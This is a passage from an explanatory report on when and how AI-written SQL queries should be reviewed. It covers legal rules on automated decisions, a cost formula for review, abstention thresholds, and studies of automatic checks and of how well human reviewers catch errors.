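A high approval rate does not prove that the review is poor. Suppose employees approve 198 of 200 listed accounts. If only two accounts were listed by mistake and the employees removed both, their work was perfect. If 20 were listed by mistake, they missed at least 18. The approval rate is 99 percent in both cases, so the bank needs other evidence, such as a note of what the employee examined in each account and an independent check of some approved freezes. Without such evidence, a court that sees employees almost always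 following the list could reasonably conclude that the list plays the determining role.

The bank might rely on an exception instead. Under the GDPR's introductory text, a law may authorise automated decisions to monitor for fraud and tax evasion. The bank would need such a law, with safeguards, and its own suspicion of fraud would not be enough.

The AI Act may not help the couple. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes that the act's credit category excludes fraud detection. Recital 58, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, also excludes systems provided for under EU law to detect fraud in financial services. A list can therefore fall outside the act's high-risk category and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

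Another EU regulation, on money laundering, applies from July 2027. According to the copy on Springlex (2024), it requires "meaningful human intervention" before a bank acts on an automated system's output to refuse a customer or end the relationship. The passage does not mention freezing an account, but it would cover closing the account afterwards.

The safest course is to have someone examine each account the query returns before the bank freezes it. For 200 accounts at 15 minutes each, that takes 50 hours. Reviewing the SQL once would also have revealed the double counting and saved much of that time, but someone would still have to examine the accounts individually, because a correct query can select a person with a good explanation for the cash.

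### When a review is worth its cost

For queries that no law or internal rule requires a person to check, an organisation can use a simple cost rule. Review pays when

chance of error × catch rate × loss from an error > cost of review + expected cost of false alarms

The left side is the average loss that one review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs.

- **Chance of error** is the probability that this query returns a wrong result. The assistant's overall error rate is a starting point, but the rate for similar queries is better.
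- **Catch rate** is the share of wrong queries that the reviewer detects in time.
- **Loss from an error** is the additional harm, in money, if a wrong result goes into use instead of being caught and corrected. It should include harm to patients, customers and others outside the organisation.
- **Cost of review** is mainly the reviewer's time, plus any cost of the delay.
- **Expected cost of false alarms** is the chance that the query is correct, multiplied by the share of correct queries that reviewers reject and by the cost of each such rejection, such as an analyst's time spent rewriting a query that had nothing wrong with it.

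Like error tolerance, the loss depends on how people will use the result.

### Ten thousand queries a month

Suppose a company's staff ask 10,000 questions a month, and the assistant answers 99.9 percent of them correctly. Each review takes an analyst 12 minutes, which costs 15 dollars at 75 dollars an hour. We assume that reviewers catch 70 percent of wrong queries, and we leave out false alarms for now.

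Checking every query takes 2,000 hours a month, the work of about 12 full-time analysts, and costs 150,000 dollars. Reviewers catch 7 of the 10 wrong queries, so each caught error costs about 21,400 dollars.

Now suppose that 500 of the queries are high-stakes and contain 5 of the 10 errors. Checking only those costs 7,500 dollars and catches 3.5 errors a month on average, or about 2,140 dollars per caught error.

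| Queries checked | Monthly cost | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | $150,000 | 7 | about $21,400 |
| The 500 high-stakes queries | $7,500 | 3.5 | about $2,140 |
| The other 9,500 | $142,500 | 3.5 | about $40,700 |

The last row matters most to a company that already checks the 500 and is deciding whether to check the rest. The company would pay about $40,700 for each additional error caught, almost twice the average cost per error of checking everything.

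The saving in this example comes from the higher error rate among the 500 queries, which is 1 percent. If the queries were high-stakes but had only the average error rate, they would contain half an error a month, and catching each error would again cost about 21,400 dollars. Checking them could still be worthwhile, because each error would do more damage. A company therefore needs to look for queries that are likely to be wrong and also for queries that would do serious harm if they were wrong.

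Better accuracy raises the loss at which a review pays for itself. With the same 15-dollar review and 70 percent catch rate, the break-even points are:

| Accuracy for this kind of query | Loss per error at which review breaks even |
|---|---|
| 99 percent | about $2,140 |
| 99.9 percent | about $21,400 |
| 99.99 percent | about $214,000 |

An improvement in the assistant's accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent could justify ending the review of a query whose errors cost 5,000 dollars, but not of a figure in the annual accounts where an error would cost 2 million dollars. At 99.9 percent accuracy, a 15-dollar review of that figure still prevents an average loss of 1,400 dollars. The assistant would need to be about 99.999 percent accurate on such figures before the review cost more than it saved.

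A cheaper, less thorough review is sometimes the better choice. If a quick look at the result costs 2 dollars and catches 20 percent of errors, then at 99.9 percent accuracy it pays for itself once an error costs more than 10,000 dollars, whereas the full review does so only above 21,400 dollars. A second full review is harder to justify because the first has already removed most of the errors. Even if the second reviewer caught 70 percent of the remaining errors, an error would have to cost more than about 71,000 dollars for the second review to pay for itself.

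False alarms cost less than one might expect, but they can undermine the review. If reviewers wrongly reject 2 percent of the 9,990 correct queries and each rejection costs 50 dollars, that adds about 10,000 dollars a month to the cost of checking every query. The reviewers would then be rejecting about 200 correct queries and only 7 wrong ones. Analysts who find nothing wrong with 97 percent of rejected queries may stop taking rejections seriously.

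### When the assistant should abstain

The cost rule concerns whether to add a review. An assistant can also abstain, and in 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow published a rule for how confident it should be before it answers. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule for hospital databases.

Count a correct answer as a gain of 1 and an abstention as 0. A wrong answer costs λ (lambda), which measures how bad it is compared with the value of a right one. If the assistant has a probability *q* of being correct, the average value of answering is

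*q* × 1 − (1 − *q*) × λ

Answering is worthwhile if this is at least 0. Collecting the terms with *q* gives *q* × (1 + λ) ≥ λ, and so

*q* ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

| λ | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent |
| 4 | 80 percent |
| 9 | 90 percent |
| 99 | 99 percent |
| 999 | 99.9 percent |

A threshold of 99.9 percent is right when λ is 999, meaning that one wrong answer cancels the benefit of 999 correct ones. If a correct answer saves 10 dollars of an analyst's time, a wrong one would have to lose 9,990 dollars to justify that threshold. If a mistake on an internal question costs 90 dollars, λ is 9, and a 99.9 percent threshold would withhold many useful answers.

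The threshold applies to each answer separately, so it is much stricter than requiring an average accuracy of 99.9 percent. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 answers are certain to be right and the other 100 each have a 90 percent chance of being right. If the assistant gives all 10,000, it makes 10 errors on average, for an accuracy of 99.9 percent. With a threshold of 99.9 percent, it would withhold the 100 uncertain answers, which avoids the 10 errors but also loses 90 correct answers. At λ = 999, the benefit of avoiding those errors far outweighs the loss of the correct answers.

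The formula assumes that abstaining scores zero. If the database may not hold the answer, abstaining might be correct, so the threshold should be slightly higher. Song and colleagues give the threshold as (λ + ε) / (1 + λ), where ε is the chance that the answer is missing. In their tests, this correction barely changed the results.

They tested the rule on about 2,100 questions about intensive-care records, using separate software to estimate whether each answer was right. The strongest of their five models, GPT-4o from 2024, originally answered 84 percent of the questions, and 54 percent of those answers were correct. Setting λ to 1 reduced the share of questions answered to 55 percent and raised accuracy to 69 percent. With λ at 9, the software withheld almost every answer, because its confidence exceeded 90 percent on only three questions. Current models would probably do better, but the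 result shows that a high threshold can make an assistant withhold nearly all its answers.

Chow's rule also depends on good calibration. If the assistant reports 99.9 percent confidence but is right only 98 percent of the time, it will give answers it should have withheld. Measuring confidence is a separate problem, but the sample sizes calculated earlier also apply to the answers above the threshold.

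In practice, an uncertain answer can go to a reviewer instead of being withheld for good. The cost rule then gives a different threshold. Leaving out false alarms, the assistant can answer without review if its confidence is at least

1 − cost of review / (catch rate × loss from an error)

If a review costs 15 dollars and catches 70 percent of errors, it is worth the cost when the probability that the query is correct is below about 97.9 percent for a potential loss of 1,000 dollars, or 99.98 percent for a loss of 100,000 dollars. The same assistant can therefore use a lower threshold for a question about office supplies than for one about a regulatory return.

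### Losses that nobody can estimate

A hospital can't easily put a price on a patient's lost sight, and a bank rarely knows in advance what a wrong exposure figure would cost. If the losses are guesses, a formula based on them can make an arbitrary choice look scientific. A manager who wants to cut the review budget can also manipulate the result simply by choosing a lower loss estimate.

But applying the rule seldom requires an exact figure. In the monthly example, the reviewer only has to know whether a typical error would cost more or less than 21,400 dollars. A wrong count of visitors to the staff canteen would clearly cost less, and an error in a recall list that could leave someone blind would clearly cost more. Only the cases in between need a careful estimate, and an organisation that can't produce one can choose to review them.

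The chance of error is also uncertain, especially for small groups of queries. If an organisation has checked 500 queries of one kind and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent by the rule of three. The organisation should enter that upper limit in the formula instead of zero. This lowers the break-even loss to about 3,600 dollars, so the organisation reviews more queries until it has better evidence. It should also keep checking a random sample of the queries that the rule exempts, so that it can detect a rise in their error rate.

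### Rare disasters

The average loss per error is a poor basis for deciding on review when almost all errors are cheap and a very few are ruinous. Suppose a typical error costs 100 dollars, but one in 10,000 costs 50 million. The average loss is then about 5,100 dollars, well below the break-even point of 21,400, so under the cost rule a company would skip review. A company with 10 errors a month would expect a 50-million-dollar error about once in 83 years. Its records for the past five years would almost certainly contain none, so the company would estimate the average loss at 100 dollars.

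Even a correct average would mislead a company that could not survive losing 50 million dollars, because the small savings from years without such a loss would not help it after it had failed. Insurers and bank supervisors manage similar risks by limiting the largest loss as well as the average loss.

An organisation could do the same for queries, for example by requiring a review whenever a plausible error could cost more than 1 million dollars, however unlikely the error is. In the earlier finance example, the limit is 3 million dollars, and a person checks every figure that could change profit by at least that much.

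A limit can also apply to what happens after a query. A bank could allow no more than 20 account freezes from one list until a senior investigator has looked at the first few cases, and a hospital could send recall letters in batches. If the query is wrong, the damage is limited to the first batch. These limits help with clustered errors, which the cost rule handles poorly because it treats each query separately. If one wrong definition makes forty figures wrong, checking the definition once may prevent forty losses.

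### Who pays and who is harmed

An organisation that skips a review saves money, but someone else often bears the resulting loss. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an account is on the freeze list by mistake, and a review catches 70 percent of such mistakes. A wrongful freeze costs the bank 500 dollars in complaint handling and the customer 5,000 dollars in missed payments and lost business. If the bank counts only its own losses, a 15-dollar review prevents an average loss of 3.50 dollars and seems wasteful. If it includes the customer's losses, the review prevents an average loss of 38.50 dollars and is worthwhile.

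Counting everyone's losses corrects that calculation but answers only part of the objection. A total can still justify seriously harming one person to save thousands of others small amounts. It can also understate the harm to people with little money. A week without access to 300 dollars may look like a small loss in the bank's figures and still leave a family without food.

This is the best argument for fixed rules that require a human check for certain uses, regardless of the formula's result. Article 22 of the GDPR works partly this way, since the right it gives the couple with the joint account does not depend on whether a review would save money. A hospital could likewise forbid removing a patient from a waiting list based on a query alone.

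Fixed rules also have drawbacks. They send many correct queries to reviewers, who may then have less time for the doubtful ones. They also need clear boundaries, because people under pressure will find ways around them, for instance by splitting a large request into several below the limit. An organisation should therefore keep the list of mandatory reviews short, define it by how people will use the result, and let the cost rule decide the rest.

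## Automatic checks that pick out doubtful queries

The cost rule depends on how likely a particular query is to be wrong, which an assistant's average error rate predicts poorly. Software can estimate this better by examining the query, the steps that led to it, or the result it gives on test data. The organisation can then send the most doubtful queries to a reviewer or have the assistant abstain.

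Like a human reviewer, an automatic check has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, and making it stricter usually raises both. Many checks give each query a score instead of passing or failing it. Researchers compare such scores using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct query scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

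### Agreement among drafts and token probabilities

The simplest check is whether a query runs and returns rows. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) found that this check was no better than chance at predicting whether the query was correct. He had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, write eight drafts for each of 800 BIRD questions and took the most frequent draft as the answer. Only 45 percent of the answers were correct, so the values below may not hold for current assistants.

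Agreement among the drafts was more informative. The model writes each draft with some randomness, and software counts how many are identical. Seven identical drafts out of eight suggest confidence, while eight different ones suggest guessing. This count had an AUROC of 0.675. Grouping the drafts by their results instead of their text lowered the AUROC to 0.613.

Agreement between drafts doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If all eight drafts join the loan table to the collateral table, they all count the Harbour Mills loan twice and still agree. Richardson found that agreement was a weaker signal on simpler queries, where the drafts often agreed on a wrong answer. It worked better (0.804) on queries that contain another query, because the drafts tended to differ when the model had difficulty.

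A check based on token probabilities requires only one draft of the query. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens in a query had high probabilities on average, the software treats the query as reliable. The AUROC was 0.669, about the same as for agreement. A high probability means that a token was likely to follow the text before it, and a wrong calculation can consist entirely of likely tokens. Some suppliers, including Anthropic, also don't give customers these probabilities.

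### A second model as judge

An organisation can show a second model the question, the table descriptions and the query, and ask whether the query is right. In Richardson's test, GPT-4o reached an AUROC of 0.770 as a judge and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.776. The two often made different mistakes, and combining their scores raised the AUROC to 0.822, the best result in the study.

A judge should be at least as capable as the model it checks. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.724 when judging its own queries but only 0.677 when judging the stronger GPT-4.1-mini's. An organisation that pairs the newest assistant with a cheap judge may therefore miss subtler errors. Access to the data may help. Jin and Zhu's AI reviewer, which could query the database, found 138 of 161 known errors in BIRD's answer key. But Zhu and Choi's reviewer found only about a quarter of all errors.

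Judges' scores also need calibration before anyone can treat them as probabilities. When Richardson asked GPT-4o-mini to review and revise its own queries, it reported at least 90 percent confidence in 99 percent of them, although fewer than half were correct. After he adjusted the combined judges' scores using queries whose correctness he knew, the stated probability differed from the actual share of correct queries by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 32 for GPT-4o's unadjusted scores.

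A well-calibrated assistant can still be inaccurate. When Richardson combined all the signals and aimed for an error rate of at most 30 percent, the system answered 27 percent of the questions and got 24 percent of those wrong.

He also trained smaller, cheaper models as judges, using 6,400 queries labelled as correct or wrong. They scored about 0.77 to 0.80 on databases seen in training but only about 0.66 on new ones. A bank could therefore train a useful judge on its own reviewed queries, but a small ready-made one probably wouldn't work as well on its database.

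### Translating the query back and running it on invented data

Google researchers Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) tested two more elaborate checks in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*. In the first, which they call "round-trip critique", a model receives the SQL and the table descriptions, but not the user's question, and writes the question that the SQL would answer. A second model rates the agreement between the two questions from 1 to 5, and the check rejects the query if the rating is below 4.

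The faulty HbA1c query would probably translate back into "Which patients have ever had an HbA1c above 9?", which reveals that "latest" is missing. The faulty loan query might translate back into "What is the total balance of Harbour Mills' secured loans?" This matches what the credit officer asked, so the check would pass the query even though it counts a loan twice.

The second check, synthetic execution, could catch that error. A model reads the question, invents a tiny database and works out the right answer from it. The software then runs the query on the invented data and compares the result with the model's answer. For the credit officer's question, the model might invent one loan of 100 dollars with two pieces of collateral. The right answer is 100, but the query returns 200, so the check rejects it. If the invented loan had only one piece of collateral, the faulty query would pass.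 The method relies on the assumption that a model can construct a small example with a clear answer more easily than it can write faultless SQL. The method also needs no real patient or customer records.

The researchers tested these checks on three benchmarks, including BIRD. They used the reference queries and queries from an advanced text-to-SQL system, and ran every check with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For comparison, they included a simple judge that reads the question and the SQL. When they combined checks, they flagged a query if any one check rejected it.

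| Check | Wrong queries caught | Correct queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple judge | 22.5 percent | 6.2 percent |
| Round-trip critique | 34.2 percent | 15.8 percent |
| Synthetic execution | 40.5 percent | 16.9 percent |
| Both new methods | 59.8 percent | 30.5 percent |
| All three | 63.6 percent | 32.6 percent |

The study needed all three checks to flag 64 percent of errors, and together they also wrongly flagged almost a third of correct queries. The two new methods together take more than 90 seconds per query. An organisation could run them after showing the answer, but someone may use the answer before the checks finish.

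The researchers read 40 cases to see what had gone wrong. Some of the faulty queries that went undetected left out a requested column or loosened a filter, for instance by replacing AND with OR. Some false alarms involved correct queries that used an unusual method. In a separate review, they found faults in the invented data. One invented database recorded missing heights as −1, which distorted the average the query was supposed to calculate.

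### False alarms that were real errors

Some apparent false alarms were caused by flaws in the benchmarks. Synthetic execution rejected 1,067 reference queries, and the researchers examined 90 of them by hand. In 63 cases, the reference query was wrong or the question was ambiguous. A rejection was more reliable when the check accepted the text-to-SQL system's query for the same question. The benchmark was flawed in 43 of the 45 such cases they examined, compared with 20 of the 45 in which the check rejected both queries.

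From this sample, Alrashed and colleagues estimate that synthetic execution flags only about 4 percent of correct queries (99 percent confidence interval, 1.8 to 8.6) and catches about 59 percent of wrong ones. These estimates apply to synthetic execution alone, so they do not show how many false alarms the three checks produce together.

The researchers also claim that flawed benchmark labels caused more than two-thirds of the text-to-SQL system's apparent failures. Their sample doesn't quite support this, because they drew it from reference queries that the check had rejected. The sample does show that rejected reference queries are often wrong, so the check is useful for correcting benchmark labels.

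### Error signals in individual clauses

A score can flag a doubtful query but doesn't show a reviewer where to look. *SQLens* describes a system that checks individual clauses for particular faults. It uses signs of error from the database, such as a filter that matches no rows or a join that uses more tables than necessary, and from a language model that compares the query with the question.

In one example, a user asks how many women opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch. The correct answer is 26, but the query returns 0 because it filters for "jesenik" without the capital letter and for "Female" where the database stores "F". Fixing both filters raises the result to 23, which is still wrong but much more plausible. The remaining fault is a join that matches client numbers to unrelated account numbers. SQLens flags the account table as unnecessary, which directs the reviewer to the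 faulty join.

Each signal can be wrong, so SQLens combines them through weak supervision, a statistical method that needs no known correct answers. The method treats each signal as a vote and estimates the signal's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. SQLens then uses the combined votes to train a classifier that labels queries as probably correct or probably wrong.

An organisation could add checks for its own known problems. A database usually records which columns are unique keys, so software can detect that a join from loans to collateral may repeat a loan. A rule that flags any SUM after such a join would catch the Harbour Mills error without a language model. A rule that flags filters that match nothing would catch the diabetes code with the misplaced dot.

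SQLens also tries to repair the queries it flags, but it can break correct ones in the process. On BIRD queries that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written from a basic prompt, it repaired 66 wrong queries and broke 16 correct ones. Simply asking the model to review its own queries repaired 22 and broke 21.

### Scores that penalise wrong answers

An assistant can also abstain when a check rejects its query. Ordinary execution accuracy counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers the score. According to Song and colleagues, the TrustSQL benchmark introduced a score that penalises wrong answers. This score became the official measure of the EHRSQL 2024 shared task, a research competition on questions about hospital records.

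| What the assistant does | Score |
|---|---|
| Answers correctly | +1 |
| Refuses an unanswerable question | +1 |
| Refuses an answerable question | 0 |
| Gives a wrong answer or answers an unanswerable question | −λ |

The penalty λ is the same as in Chow's rule. It can change which system looks better, as Google's results show. Alrashed and colleagues use a simpler version in which every refusal scores 0. Without checks, their text-to-SQL system answered every question and got 73 percent right. With all three checks, it answered 59 percent of the questions and got 83 percent of those right.

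| Penalty | Score without checks | Score with all three checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 5 | −0.62 | −0.01 |

At a penalty of 1, the checks do more harm than good because they withhold too many correct answers. At a penalty of 2, they are worthwhile. At 5, which extends the researchers' calculation, even the checked system does slightly worse than one that refuses every question. A penalty of 5 is modest for a hospital, where the harm from one wrong answer may far outweigh the benefit of five correct ones.

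### Reading the assistant's working record

Many assistants try several queries before they answer, leaving a record of their reasoning, the SQL, the results and any error messages. Sentinel, the software Song and colleagues used to test Chow's rule, has two classifiers that read this record. One estimates whether the database can answer the question, and the other estimates whether the answer will be correct. The researchers trained them on records of past questions with known outcomes. They included unfinished records so that Sentinel can stop an assistant partway through an attempt that will probably fail.

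Sentinel also counts events such as failed queries and references to columns that don't exist. Another warning sign is a value in the SQL that appears neither in the question nor in any earlier result, because the model may have made it up.

The classifiers were overconfident at first. For GPT-4o-mini, 44 percent of answers received a score of at least 0.9, but only 71 percent of those were correct. Isotonic regression corrected this by replacing each score with the share of correct answers among past answers with similar scores, while keeping the scores in the same order. On new questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about 25 percentage points to between 3 and 7, depending on the assistant.

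At a penalty of 1, the rise in GPT-4o's accuracy from 54 to 69 percent lifted its score from 0.08 to 0.24, even though Sentinel withheld many answers. Refusing every question would have scored 0.03, because 3 percent of the questions were unanswerable. At penalties of 4 and 9, Sentinel withheld almost all of GPT-4o's answers and scored about the same as refusing everything. That was still much better than GPT-4o without Sentinel, which scored −3.02 at a penalty of 9.

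These accuracy figures depend on lenient marking, which accepted answers that differed from the reference result if a language model classified them as equivalent. Under strict matching, 52 percent of the answers delivered at a penalty of 1 were correct, instead of 69 percent. Two of the researchers re-marked 100 disputed answers. Where they agreed with each other, the model's classification differed from theirs about a quarter of the time.

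Sentinel worked best on two of the weakest models tested, with an AUROC of about 0.92 on both. These models were right only 22 and 9 percent of the time, and their failures left obvious traces, such as error messages. GPT-4o's failures looked more like its successes, and Sentinel's AUROC on it was 0.76. Weak models' errors were not always easy to detect, however. Llama 3.1 8B was right 31 percent of the time, and the AUROC was only 0.71. Although the study appeared in October 2026, its five models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models should give more correct answers, but Song and colleagues warn that the signal may fade as assistants improve and their failures become less obvious.

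This matters for a supplier that claims 99.9 percent accuracy, because almost all the obvious failures must already be gone. Sentinel also needs new training records for each assistant, and an assistant that makes one error in a thousand answers provides very few failures to learn from.

### Questions that the database cannot answer

Sentinel's other classifier recognised unanswerable questions almost perfectly for GPT-4o, with an AUROC of 0.98. This was easy because the test's unanswerable questions followed a few short templates. A simple program that used only the words in the question reached about 0.96.

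In *Query Carefully*, Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025) used more varied questions. They gave Llama 3.3 70B rules for recognising questions it should not answer, with examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, and tested it on 80 unanswerable ones about a cancer database. It recognised nearly 80 percent. The model did very well when the database had no suitable column, which it could tell from the table descriptions. It recognised only half of the questions about values that don't exist, such as genes overexpressed in "Martian cancer tissues", because a list of columns does not show what they contain. It did worst, at 30 percent, when several columns could fit, as in "What is the score for EGFR in lung cancer?" (EGFR is a gene). There were only ten questions of each kind, so the percentages for each kind are rough.

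A check that handles both unanswerable questions and wrong queries has to balance the two tasks. *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025) contains 4,200 cases drawn from three public hospital databases. Each case pairs a question with a query from one of seven text-to-SQL systems. The cases are split equally among those with a correct query, a wrong query, an ambiguous question and an unanswerable question. The check must keep the correct queries, repair the wrong ones and recognise the ambiguous and unanswerable questions.

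The researchers tried several designs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, including these three:

| Design | Correct queries kept | Wrong queries repaired | Ambiguous questions recognised | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the question, then check the SQL | 80.4% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 93.0% |
| Do both in one step | 97.9% | 49.6% | 31.6% | 70.7% |
| Use the classification as advice, then recheck | 95.9% | 53.8% | 39.0% | 86.8% |

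The first design caught the most unanswerable questions, but it also rejected nearly a fifth of the answerable questions that already had a correct query. The second kept almost all the correct queries but missed more of the unanswerable questions. The third was a better compromise because the model could override the classification after reading the SQL.

All the designs were poor at recognising ambiguity. Lee and colleagues describe models that approved a query for "Find patients with sufficient data", although nobody had defined "sufficient". For recurring terms, an agreed definition in the semantic layer is more dependable than a check that misses most ambiguous questions.

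### Why most flags are false when errors are rare

All these studies tested systems that made many errors. When errors are rare, even a good check produces mostly false alarms, because correct queries far outnumber wrong ones.

Suppose a check catches 64 percent of errors, as Google's combined checks did, and flags 5 percent of correct queries. The 5 percent is an assumption. It is close to the revised estimate for synthetic execution alone and far below the 32.6 percent measured for the three checks together. If staff ask 10,000 questions and the assistant is 99.9 percent accurate, there are 10 wrong queries and 9,990 correct ones:

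wrong queries flagged: 0.64 × 10 = 6.4

correct queries flagged: 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500

Only about 6 of some 506 flags are real, or one in 79. The same check looks much better on a less accurate assistant:

| Assistant's accuracy | Wrong queries flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 640 | 1,090 | 59 percent |
| 99 percent | 64 | 559 | 11 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 6.4 | 506 | 1.3 percent |
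| 99.99 percent | 0.64 | 501 | 0.13 percent |

With the 32.6 percent false-alarm rate that Google measured, the 99.9 percent assistant would produce about 3,260 flags, of which 6 would be real.

The catch rate would probably fall as well, because a supplier may already use agreement among drafts or an AI judge to choose the final query. The remaining errors would be ones those checks missed, so running the same checks again would find few of them.

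Automatic repair is even less suitable for a very accurate assistant. The one-step design in SCARE failed to keep 2.1 percent of correct queries. At that rate, it would spoil or reject about 210 of the 9,990 correct queries while repairing at most 10 wrong ones.

### Using checks to rank queries

An automatic check can save money even if only 1.3 percent of the queries it flags contain errors. The 506 flagged queries contain 6.4 errors, while 506 random queries would contain half an error on average. If a review costs 15 dollars and catches 70 percent of errors, as in the earlier example, reviewing the flagged queries costs about 7,600 dollars a month and catches 4.5 errors. That is about 1,700 dollars per error caught, compared with 21,400 dollars when every query is reviewed.

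In the cost rule, a flag changes the chance of error and so the loss at which a review pays for itself:

| Query | Chance of error | Loss at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.3 percent | about $1,700 |
| Before any check | 0.1 percent | about $21,400 |
| Not flagged | 0.04 percent | about $56,500 |

An organisation can therefore let low-stakes queries through without review if the check doesn't flag them, and set a much lower stakes threshold for reviewing those it does flag. If it has a calibrated probability that each query is wrong, it can multiply that by the likely loss from an error and review the queries with the highest results first. Reviewers would then check a slightly doubtful figure for the annual accounts before a very doubtful count of canteen visitors.

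Two AI judges from different suppliers seem to be the best general signal for ranking queries by how doubtful they are, and synthetic execution is worth the extra time for important queries. The studies used different questions and models, so their results don't show which of the two is better. Clause-level rules need little computation and show the reviewer where to look. Token probabilities and agreement among drafts rank queries only weakly, so they should not be the only basis for leaving a query unreviewed.

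None of these signals can replace a reviewer for high-stakes queries. In the example, 3.6 of the 10 errors raise no flag. Reviewing an unflagged query is worthwhile if an error would cost more than 56,500 dollars, so a figure for the annual accounts still needs review if getting it wrong would cost 2 million dollars. Checks that compare the question with the SQL will also pass a query that correctly applies a wrong definition or runs on incomplete data, as with England's missing COVID-19 cases. If a second program approves a list of accounts to freeze, its approval does not count as the human involvement that keeps a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

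## How well people catch wrong queries

The cost rule depends on the catch rate, which the examples so far have assumed is 70 percent. Nobody has measured how many wrong queries a reviewer catches when only one in a thousand is wrong. Errors were common in the available experiments, which should have made them easier to catch, but people mostly caught or repaired between 40 and 70 percent of them.

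### Reviewers who know SQL

In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning and colleagues (2024) asked 26 people, from SQL novices to experienced users, to repair AI-written queries that were all wrong. Each participant worked through 22 queries in 45 minutes. They repaired about 56 percent, and a successful repair took just under two minutes on average. They repaired 73 percent of the easy queries but only 30 percent of the hard ones. They also repaired fewer than half of the queries with a faulty join, the kind of error that doubled the Harbour Mills loan.

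The repair rate is an imperfect measure of how often reviewers catch wrong queries. These participants knew that every query was wrong, whereas a reviewer has to notice the error first. On the other hand, a reviewer can reject a query without knowing how to fix it.

*How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used much harder queries. Its 16 participants, half of whom had less than a year's SQL experience, had up to 20 minutes for each of four wrong queries and could use ChatGPT on three. They finished 37 of 59 attempts, submitting 24 correct repairs and 13 queries that were still wrong. They typically spent 5.5 minutes working out what the query did and 1.3 minutes verifying a repair.

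GPT-5.4 alone repaired 90 to 100 percent of the same queries, while participants who could consult ChatGPT got 23 of their 32 finished tasks right. One possible reason for the gap is that participants asked ChatGPT to find or fix the fault in only about a quarter of their requests. In most of the others, they asked it to explain something or check an idea.

In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) had ten analysts and graduate students answer 12 BIRD questions using an assistant based on GPT-4o, while ten others wrote their own SQL for the same questions. The group with the assistant took 31 percent less time per question but got 46 percent right, compared with 64 percent for the group without it. With so few people, the gap in accuracy could be due to chance, and one session in which the assistant kept timing out explains part of it.

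More than half of the AI group's wrong answers were silent errors. When asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten participants submitted a query that also counted surnames such as Adams and returned 39 instead of 21, even though they could all see the SQL on the screen. Participants' confidence was also an unreliable sign of a correct answer. In the four AI sessions with usable sound, participants expressed satisfaction during 23 tasks, and 10 of those ended in a wrong answer. The researchers did not keep the assistant's original queries, so nobody can calculate how many errors the participants caught.

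Tian, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested SQLsynth, a tool that points reviewers to possible errors, in *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation*. Twelve Adobe employees had to produce matching pairs of questions and queries. SQLsynth supplied a query and a proposed question, and highlighted in red any part of one that had no counterpart in the other.

| Method | Pairs in five minutes | Invalid SQL or empty result | Question and query do not match | Correct pairs |
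|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2.0 | 29.2% | 5.2% | 65.6% |
| With ChatGPT | 3.75 | 18.7% | 8.3% | 72.9% |
| With SQLsynth | 8.75 | 0% | 4.4% | 95.6% |

Better checking explains little of the jump to 95.6 percent. SQLsynth builds its queries from grammar rules and the table descriptions, so they were all valid before anyone reviewed them. In the fourth column, the relevant one for silent errors, SQLsynth did only slightly better than work by hand. The study had 12 people working in five-minute sessions, so the differences in that column amount to only a few pairs.

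### Reviewers who know the subject but not SQL

Most nurses and credit officers can't read the SQL behind an answer. In *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), Rai, Weiland and colleagues asked 97 students without programming experience to judge 30 answers from a text-to-SQL model, 13 of them wrong. The students saw the question, a few sample rows, the result and some form of explanation. After each judgement, they learned whether they were right.

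Reviewers caught 48 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 30 percent of the correct ones. Overall, 60.4 percent of their judgements were right. Someone who accepted every answer would have been right 56.7 percent of the time.

The students had no special knowledge of the data, unlike a credit officer, who knows her borrowers. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) studied marketing and sales professionals, whose situation is closer to hers. They judged AI-written analyses of marketing data, with plain-language explanations of the code. The researchers told them repeatedly that the AI often made mistakes and asked them to look for some. The participants still often missed serious flaws, many of which took no technical knowledge to recognise. None of these studies tested clinicians or bank staff on their own records, so their catch rates are unknown.

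Knowing the subject probably helps most when the wrong result looks wrong. In *There must be an error here!*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) ran an experiment within a coding test for job applicants at a large international economic organisation. They arranged the task so that the same simple mistake gave some applicants an expected result and others a surprising one. Applicants were almost 20 percent more likely to detect the mistake when the result surprised them.

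Professional analysts seem to work in a similar way. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises a study of 22 analysts who checked AI-written analyses. They started by asking what the tool had done. When something looked wrong, they checked whether the data made sense. This helps catch an inflated loan total, but not a patient missing from a recall list, because nothing in the list looks wrong.

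### Why people accept a machine's answer

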